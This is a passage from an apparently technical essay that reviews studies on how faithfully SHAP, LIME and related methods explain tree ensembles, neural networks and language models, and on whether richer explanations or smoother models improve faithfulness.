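Even an exact SHAP score combines a feature's own effect with its share of every interaction. In the mortality model of Lundberg and colleagues, the SHAP score for a systolic blood pressure of 180 ranges from about 0.2 to 0.6 across people, measured in the model's output, the logarithm of the risk of death. The scores vary mostly because high blood pressure raises the predicted risk more in younger people. Each score is correct, but one person's scores don't show that age changed the effect of blood pressure.

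Lundberg and colleagues also asked 33 people to explain small trees that compute a "sickness score", and the average answers matched SHAP in all twelve cases. In one tree, fever and cough each add 2 points, and having both adds another 6. Compared with a patient who has neither symptom, a patient with both scores 10 points higher, and SHAP assigns 5 to each symptom. People evidently find this equal split natural, even though curing only the fever would lower the score by 8.

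### A readable model that misrepresents the data

Lundberg and colleagues argue that boosted trees can be more interpretable than linear models. Using real health records, they simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index (BMI). Age had a linear effect on the log-odds, while the effect of BMI changed in eleven steps from a straight line to a U-shape. They then trained a logistic regression and boosted trees on all the features and added up the absolute SHAP scores of every feature except age and BMI.

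As the BMI effect became more curved, the regression gave more weight to irrelevant features. Related features made up for a curve that a linear model couldn't represent, as in Rudin's argument about COMPAS. The boosted trees used only age and BMI throughout.

The regression used the irrelevant features, and the SHAP scores correctly reflected this, so the result isn't evidence that the regression's explanations are less faithful. It is a good reason not to treat a regression's weights as facts about health.

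### A low score for CatBoost

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations of a logistic regression with those of boosted trees trained in XGBoost and CatBoost. Its fidelity score measures how well an explanation reproduces the model's decisions on 50 test records.

| Data | Method | Logistic regression | XGBoost | CatBoost |
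|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | LIME | 0.979 | 0.977 | 0.96 |
| Adult (census income) | SHAP | 0.613 | 0.877 | 0.777 |
| German Credit | LIME | 0.984 | 0.999 | 0.979 |
| German Credit | SHAP | 0.910 | 0.821 | 0.670 |

Bodria and colleagues suggest that SHAP may not be good at explaining ensembles like CatBoost. But on the census data, SHAP scores lowest on the logistic regression, for which it has an exact formula.

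The fidelity score of 0.613 is hard to interpret because of how it was calculated. SHAP doesn't fit a surrogate, so the paper used an extra classifier trained on the sum of each record's SHAP scores. The sum doesn't reflect how SHAP divides it among the features. It equals the model's output minus a constant, so if the scores explain the output behind the decision, one well-placed threshold on the sum reproduces every decision, for any model. The 0.613 therefore probably reflects the extra classifier or some other detail of the set-up.

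Bodria and colleagues also used different versions of SHAP for the three models: the linear version for the regression, TreeSHAP for XGBoost, and the sampling-based Kernel SHAP for CatBoost. A removal test in the same study gives no sign of a problem specific to CatBoost. On German Credit, the correlation between SHAP scores and the effect of removing each feature averaged 0.19 for the regression, 0.44 for XGBoost and 0.43 for CatBoost. Removal tests can't fairly compare models, but these results conflict with the fidelity score.

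### How often tree ensembles contain interactions

Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, start with a random forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. It gives a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of surviving. Their method fixes his features one at a time and attributes each change in the average prediction to the feature just fixed. If class is fixed before age, second class lowers his chance by 7 percentage points. If age is fixed first, second class raises it by 48 points, because the forest predicts much better survival for small children in second class than in third. SHAP averages over all orders and attributes 24 points to second class.

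Their alternative, iBreakDown, looks for such pairs. It compares the joint effect of two features with the sum of their separate effects:

Δᵢⱼ(interaction) = Δᵢⱼ − Δᵢ − Δⱼ

It then ranks all single effects and interactions by size. It reports a pair of features as one unit if their interaction ranks above each feature's own effect, and does not count weaker interactions.

Gosiewska and Biecek applied iBreakDown to 50 cases from each of 28 datasets, using a random forest and three sets of boosted trees with different maximum depths. A tree of depth one tests a single feature, so a sum of such trees cannot contain interactions. The shares below come from adding up the paper's per-dataset counts.

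| Model | Explanations with at least one interaction |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees, depth one | 15% |
| Boosted trees, depth two | 33% |
| Boosted trees, depth three | 46% |
| Random forest | 51% |

The paper's text says that about 71% of the explanations contain interactions, but these counts give 36% overall. The 71% figure is closer to the share of model and dataset combinations with at least one such explanation, which is 73% (82 of 112).

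The 15% for depth one must be false alarms if the explained output is the sum of the trees. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute these to correlated features. Another possible cause is that they explained probabilities rather than log-odds, since converting additive log-odds to probabilities creates interactions. Four datasets account for 192 of the 205 cases, so whatever the cause, it doesn't affect most data.

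Even with these errors, the results support the mismatch view's claim that tree depth matters because it limits how many features can interact. The pattern doesn't hold on German Credit, where iBreakDown found interactions in 17 of 50 cases at depth two, 13 at depth three and 14 for the random forest. The study also counts interactions without measuring how much error they cause in LIME or SHAP scores.

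### An audit of forests, boosted trees and a network

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, compared a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network on the same data. The models predict the level of malnutrition in regions of Madagascar from 83 features. The audit masked the k features that an explanation ranked highest, by replacing them with their means, and calculated

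Fₖ = 1 − | f(x) − f(x with the top k features masked) | / | f(x) |

They also trained a regularised version of each model, with shallower trees for the two ensembles and stronger protection against overfitting for the network.

| Model | SHAP, 3 masked | LIME, 3 masked | SHAP, 82 masked | LIME, 82 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.858 | 0.875 | 0.757 | 0.757 |
| XGBoost | 0.620 | 0.622 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
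| Neural network | 0.839 | 0.984 | 0.735 | 0.734 |
| Random forest, regularised | 0.874 | 0.883 | 0.776 | 0.776 |
| XGBoost, regularised | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.712 | 0.712 |
| Neural network, regularised | 0.947 | 0.977 | 0.803 | 0.802 |

The paper treats a high score as a sign of a faithful explanation. Its formula implies the opposite, because a high score means that masking the supposedly important features barely changed the prediction. The paper counts LIME's score of 0.984 on the network as a good result, but it means that masking LIME's top three features changed the output by only 1.6%.

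With 82 of 83 features masked, the ranking hardly matters, so LIME and SHAP get almost the same score, and the right-hand columns reflect differences between the models, not the explanations. We can roughly correct for these differences by dividing the change from masking three features by the change from masking 82. Masking SHAP's top three features produces about 58% of that larger change for the random forest, 61% for the network and all of it for XGBoost. Masking LIME's top three produces only 6% for the network.

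XGBoost's score stays at 0.620 whether 3 features are masked or 82, and at every level tested in between. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, arguing that removing features shifts an overconfident model's output by a constant fraction, whichever features are removed. But they also say that a very confident model barely reacts to masking, which would push the score towards 1, and XGBoost's scores are the lowest in the table. A simpler explanation is that XGBoost relies on three features or fewer and both methods find them, so masking more changes nothing. Masking three random features, which the audit didn't do, would distinguish the two explanations, because the score should stay near 1 if the model ignores most of its inputs.

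In either case, a flat score can't show which method ranks XGBoost's features better, since any ranking with the right top three would score the same. It also doesn't show that boosted trees are easier to explain than forests, because a model that depends on few features scores better on a removal test, as with the two linear models that had perfect explanations.

With three features masked, regularisation raised every score except LIME's for the network, which fell slightly. The increases mostly mean that the predictions reacted less to masking. With the rough correction, SHAP's share of the total change barely moved for the forest (56%) and XGBoost (99%), but it fell to 27% for the network. That drop could mean that the explanations got worse or that the network spreads its reliance over more features. The dataset has only 253 records, and the audit covered 30 of them.

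For some inputs, TreeSHAP gave every feature of the XGBoost model a score of zero. The paper interprets this as an uninformative explanation of a confident prediction, but that interpretation needs caution. SHAP scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so they can all be zero only if the two are equal. The software may have explained the wrong output. One of the four malnutrition classes has only three records, and a model that almost never predicts this class would give it nearly the same probability for every input, so its SHAP scores would be close to zero.

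### Comparisons still missing

None of these studies shows that explanations of ensembles are less faithful than explanations of single trees or networks. The large benchmark by Lundberg and colleagues covers three types of model and 21 measures, but it rescales the results within each model, which removes any difference between models. Pereira and colleagues could have compared types of model, because they used a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost on each of 32 datasets, but they reported the results only by how accurate the models were. They suggest that complicated decision boundaries affect the quality of explanations, but they didn't measure the boundaries.

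*Comparing explanations from glass-box and black-box machine-learning models*, by Kuk, Bobek and Nalepa, compares a decision tree with rules extracted from forests, networks and other models, but it scores the rules against the true labels, so its results don't measure faithfulness.

SHAP, at least, may be more accurate for tree ensembles than for networks. The audit explained its network with Kernel SHAP, which adds sampling error. TreeSHAP has no such error for a given background sample, so the same interaction could get a noisier SHAP score in a network than in a forest.

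## Whether richer explanations or smoother models remove the loss

If an explanation fails because it cannot express something in the model, researchers can add terms to the explanation or train a model that a short explanation fits. The mismatch view predicts that either change will restore faithfulness. The complexity view predicts that these changes will lead to explanations too long to read or models that predict less well.

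### Scores for groups of features

Shapley interactions extend SHAP by scoring groups of features as well as single ones. For features i and j, and a subset T of the others, the joint effect is

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

Δᵢⱼ(T) is positive if the two features do more together than separately, negative if they overlap, and zero if their effects simply add up. The pair's interaction index is a weighted average of Δᵢⱼ(T) over all subsets T, and larger groups have a similar formula. An explanation of order k scores every group of up to k features, and the scores still add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. At order 1, the scores are ordinary SHAP scores. When k equals the number of features, the scores reproduce v exactly for every subset.

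Order 2 is enough to distinguish the product x₁x₂ from ½x₁ + ½x₂ at the input (1, 1), where SHAP could not. The product gets 0 for each feature and 1 for the pair, while the linear model gets ½ for each feature and 0 for the pair.

The number of scores grows quickly as an explanation covers larger groups of features. A model with 20 features has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and scoring every group would require more than a million scores. For the loan data, with 23 features, an explanation of order 2 has 276 scores, one for each feature and each pair.

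Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) used *shapiq*, a software package for computing these scores, to measure how faithfulness changes with the order. They measured faithfulness with an R² that weights the subsets roughly as Kernel SHAP does. Adding scores for pairs of features to the single-feature scores improved faithfulness strongly across their machine learning examples, and explanations of the highest order were always exact. In artificial functions containing a single interaction, larger interactions needed a higher order.

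A short calculation shows why. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if d on/off features are all on, and every on/off combination has equal weight. The variance then divides equally among all 2ᵈ − 1 groups of features, so the best possible R² is the share of groups that the explanation includes:

| Features that must all be on | Single features | Up to pairs | Up to triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
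| 3 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.81 |

Raising the order doesn't always help, because versions of these scores differ in how they handle interactions among more features than the order allows. Faithful Shapley minimises the error directly and improves with every increase in order. k-SII, which Muschalik and colleagues recommend as a default, follows other rules and may not improve with each increase, though its pairwise scores did much better than SHAP in their tests.

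### Interactions in language models

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, measured how well explanations predict the outputs of language models. They masked random parts of a text, where each part had a 50% chance of being kept, and tested the explanation on 10,000 such copies. DistilBERT classified film reviews. The three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 answered questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and from DROP, which require counting or sorting facts in a paragraph. The table shows the R² of fitted explanations of increasing order. Blank cells are orders that required too much computation.

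| Text | Single features | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | | |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | | |

Faithfulness rises with every order, as the mismatch view predicts. The number of scores needed on HotpotQA gives the complexity view some support. A text of 15 sentences has 15 single scores but 1,940 groups of up to four sentences, and even these leave 16% of the variation unexplained. The larger model's single scores were less faithful, but the two models also had different tasks and outputs, so this doesn't show that size was the cause.

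Scoring every group is impossible for a text of several hundred words. SPEX, the method that Kang and colleagues propose, assumes that only a few groups matter and searches for those. It writes the output for a set S of kept words as

f(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^|S ∩ T|

where the sum runs over groups of words T, and |S ∩ T| is the number of words in T that the copy keeps. Each term changes sign whenever one of its words appears or disappears. SPEX chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, the kind of code that lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. From the pattern of sign changes it works out which groups have large coefficients F(T), without trying them all.

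The next table compares SPEX with a linear fit that gives every word or sentence its own weight:

| Text | R², linear fit | R², SPEX | Average number of SPEX terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 | 370 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.62 | 0.76 | 100 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 | 82 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.87 | 108 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 | 73 |
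| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.44 | 0.48 | 57 |

On the shortest reviews, which have at most 15 words, a near-perfect explanation takes 370 terms. Few people would call that readable, as the complexity view predicts. On the longest reviews, however, SPEX uses 82 terms and is more faithful than the linear fit, which has more than a thousand weights. A better-matched explanation can therefore be both shorter and more accurate, although SPEX still leaves 29% of the variation on these reviews unexplained.

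The number of terms also depends on how the explanation writes an interaction. The on/off product is one interaction score in the Shapley sense but four terms in SPEX's formula, counting the constant, and the counts are reversed for the ±1 product. Whether an explanation is short enough to read therefore depends partly on the kind of terms it uses, which supports the mismatch view.

In these experiments, SPEX needed between about 16,000 and 43,000 runs of the model for each text. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut this about tenfold by using the fact that the parts of an important interaction usually matter too. For example, if a group of three words matters, the pairs inside it tend to matter as well. Boosted trees find such patterns easily because they split on one feature at a time, so ProxySPEX trains them to imitate the language model on masked copies of one text,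 then reads the interactions off the trees.

Across four datasets, the method's explanations were about 15% to 25% more faithful than a sparse linear fit, and about 200 terms were enough to keep nearly all of that faithfulness. Butler and colleagues confirmed on an artificial function that the method can fail when a large interaction matters but its parts don't.

Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model from OpenAI, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". The extra terms in SPEX showed that these two words pushed the model towards the wrong answer in combination with "pulling" and "lever". This suggests the model recognised the famous version of the problem and answered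 that instead.

Whether people can use such explanations is less certain. Both research teams say interactions are harder to read than single scores, and Muschalik and colleagues warn of information overload. SPEX's interactions overlapped with the sentences people had marked as necessary for answering HotpotQA questions. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that people marked individual sentences, while SPEX reports combinations, so the overlap doesn't show that SPEX's output matches the way people think.

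### Local surrogates that can bend

Another way to make a surrogate richer is to make it non-linear. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) replace LIME's linear model with a sum of hinge functions such as max(0, x − t), which is flat up to t and then rises. Their method, HF-LIME, also draws its altered copies from a ball around the input, much as s-LIME samples within the neighbourhood.

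They explained a naive Bayes classifier, a random forest of 200 trees and a neural network with three hidden layers of 100 units. The study covers five datasets and six neighbourhood widths. Its comparison includes LEMON, an earlier method that samples from a ball but keeps a linear surrogate, so the effects of better sampling and a better form can be separated. Averaging the published errors over all 30 combinations of dataset and width gives these RMSEs, in units of predicted probability:

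| Explained model | LIME | LEMON (better sampling) | HF-LIME (better sampling and hinges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Random forest | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Neural network | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

HF-LIME cuts LIME's error by more than half for every model. Most of that reduction comes from LEMON's sampling, which alone achieves 76% of it for naive Bayes, 79% for the forest and 85% for the network. Adding the hinges reduces the remaining error by 44% for the forest but only 17% for the network.

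LIME's worst results confirm that much of its error did not come from the limits of linear surrogates. Always predicting a probability of ½ can never give an RMSE above 0.5, and LIME could have chosen that constant as its surrogate. Yet its RMSE exceeds 0.5 in 14 of its 90 results, eight of them on the network. In those cases LIME had fitted its surrogate to a different region from the one in which Shrestha and colleagues tested it.

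The difference in RMSE between the network and the forest falls from 0.15 under LIME to 0.11 under HF-LIME, but the network's error rises from 1.7 times the forest's to 3.3 times. The network remains the hardest of the three models to imitate on average, which fits the view that explanations are less faithful for complex models. But RMSE also depends on how much a model's output varies. On the breast cancer data, HF-LIME's error for naive Bayes is only 0.001 to 0.002 at the two largest widths, probably because the classifier gives nearly the same probability throughout. A random forest's averaged votes may also vary less than a network's output. The study doesn't report R², which would have corrected for this, or include a logistic regression as a linear model for comparison.

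The RMSE measures the surrogate's error, but the user reads feature contributions derived from the surrogate. HF-LIME takes each hinge's coefficient as its contribution, then combines the hinges that share a feature. If it adds them, the total can mislead. For example, the straight line x − t equals max(0, x − t) − max(0, t − x), so the coefficients are 1 and −1, and the feature's total would be zero even though the output rises steadily with x. The explanation keeps the faithfulness gained from the hinges only if it shows the user how the slope changes.

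### Smoothing the network itself

The other fix is to make the model smoother. A ReLU network's gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, and in an image network a tiny change to the input can switch many units at once. The gradient can therefore differ sharply between neighboring pixels, and a map of the gradients looks like noise.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, replaced the ReLU with a rounded version called softplus:

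softplus(x) = (1/b) ln(1 + e^(bx))

The softplus function with parameter b approaches the ReLU as b grows. For any finite b, its slope changes gradually and its second derivative is never more than b/4. A network built from softplus units therefore has finite curvature in any bounded region. A developer would need this property to guarantee that an explanation is locally stable.

The researchers measured how complicated an explanation looks by its expected frequency, which is high when the scores change quickly from pixel to pixel. They defined the explanation gap as the difference between the model's gradient and the gradient of the smoother surrogate that a method implicitly explains. Because the surrogate is usually inaccessible, they report the change in expected frequency instead. The table shows results for a convolutional network trained on photographs, in the paper's units and with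 b = 0.9 for the smoothed version. Grad-CAM is an explanation method that highlights whole regions of a picture.

| Explanation | Frequency, ReLU | Gap, ReLU | Frequency, smoothed | Gap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

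For the ReLU network, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM give simpler pictures but leave a large gap. The smoothed network's plain gradients are simpler still and leave no gap. How quickly the high frequencies died away depended on the sharpness of the units and only slightly on the number of layers, so this result supports the complexity view only if complexity means curvature.

However, the plain gradient's gap is zero by definition, because the measure treats the gradient as the correct explanation. This assumes that users care only about vanishingly small changes, so the sine model's overall slope of 1 would count as unfaithful. SmoothGrad's gap may similarly reflect a wider neighbourhood rather than a mistake. The frequency version of the gap is also quite coarse, since two explanations can highlight different pixels but have the same frequency.

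These figures don't measure how much smoothing reduces accuracy. ReLU networks usually learned faster, so Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training each network once it reached a set accuracy for its dataset. This makes the comparison of gradients fairer, but it hides any advantage the ReLU networks would have gained from further training.

### Training for faithful explanations

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) had earlier taken a more direct approach in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, making faithfulness part of the training objective. Their method, ExpO, minimises the usual prediction error plus a penalty weighted by γ. To calculate the penalty for one training example, it draws random points nearby, runs the network on them, fits a linear function to the outputs and takes the mean squared error of that fit.

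This penalty does not just make the model flatter, because a linear model with huge coefficients is steep everywhere but has a penalty of zero. Plumb and colleagues also found that standard penalties on the size of a network's weights did not affect how well local explanations fit. Stronger standard regularisation, as in the 2026 malnutrition audit, is therefore not a substitute for this penalty.

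They trained networks on seven regression datasets with and without the penalty, 20 times each. The table leaves out one dataset that was already almost perfectly linear. Errors are mean squared errors on test data, with the target scaled to a variance of 1.

| Dataset | Network's error, normal | Network's error, ExpO | LIME's error, normal | LIME's error, ExpO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel economy | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.041 | 0.011 |
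| Communities | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.110 | 0.079 |
| Housing | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.140 | 0.057 |
| Music | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.112 | 0.066 |
| Red wine quality | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.033 | 0.0025 |
| Song release year | 0.583 | 0.557 | 0.117 | 0.029 |

LIME's error fell by between 28% and 92%, and the networks predicted about as well as before or slightly better. So on these data, the normal networks were harder to explain faithfully than their accuracy required. Many networks fit the same records about equally well, and ordinary training does not favor those that are nearly linear around each input.

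Some of the improvement may come from ExpO reducing errors caused by LIME's sampling. On the housing data, LIME's error for the normal network was 0.14 at the input being explained, the same as its average over the small test neighbourhood. LIME had probably fitted its line over a wider region, since curvature inside the neighbourhood can hardly explain an error that is just as large at the input itself. ExpO penalised curvature over a region five times as wide as the test neighbourhood, which probably made the network straighter where LIME fitted its line.

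Plumb and colleagues also tested whether people benefit. They asked 60 online participants to raise a model's predicted house price into a target range by changing one feature at a time, using the model's explanations as a guide. They excluded six who appeared to be clicking at random. The remaining 54 took an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the normal one. The ExpO network's explanations were more useful according to 28 participants, while 11 chose the normal network's and 15 had no preference. Some who preferred the normal network said it made the target easier to hit. The researchers suspect that its erratic predictions sometimes landed in the target range by luck.

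The penalty slows training because, with d features, each calculation takes time proportional to at least d³ and requires at least d extra runs of the network. A version that needs less computation perturbs one randomly chosen feature at a time. This version had no significant effect on accuracy on average, but it raised the network's error on the communities data from 0.49 to 0.55. On most datasets, it also reduced LIME's error less than the full version did.

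ExpO produces a new model, so it cannot help a bank explain decisions that its old network has already made. It also can't remove an interaction that the task requires within the neighbourhood without losing accuracy. When the right answer is the product of two ±1 features and the neighbourhood covers all four combinations equally, the penalty reaches zero only if the network stops using the product, and it then loses the whole pattern. A bank whose task needs such an interaction can keep the accurate network and add a single term to the explanation that reports the pair as one unit.
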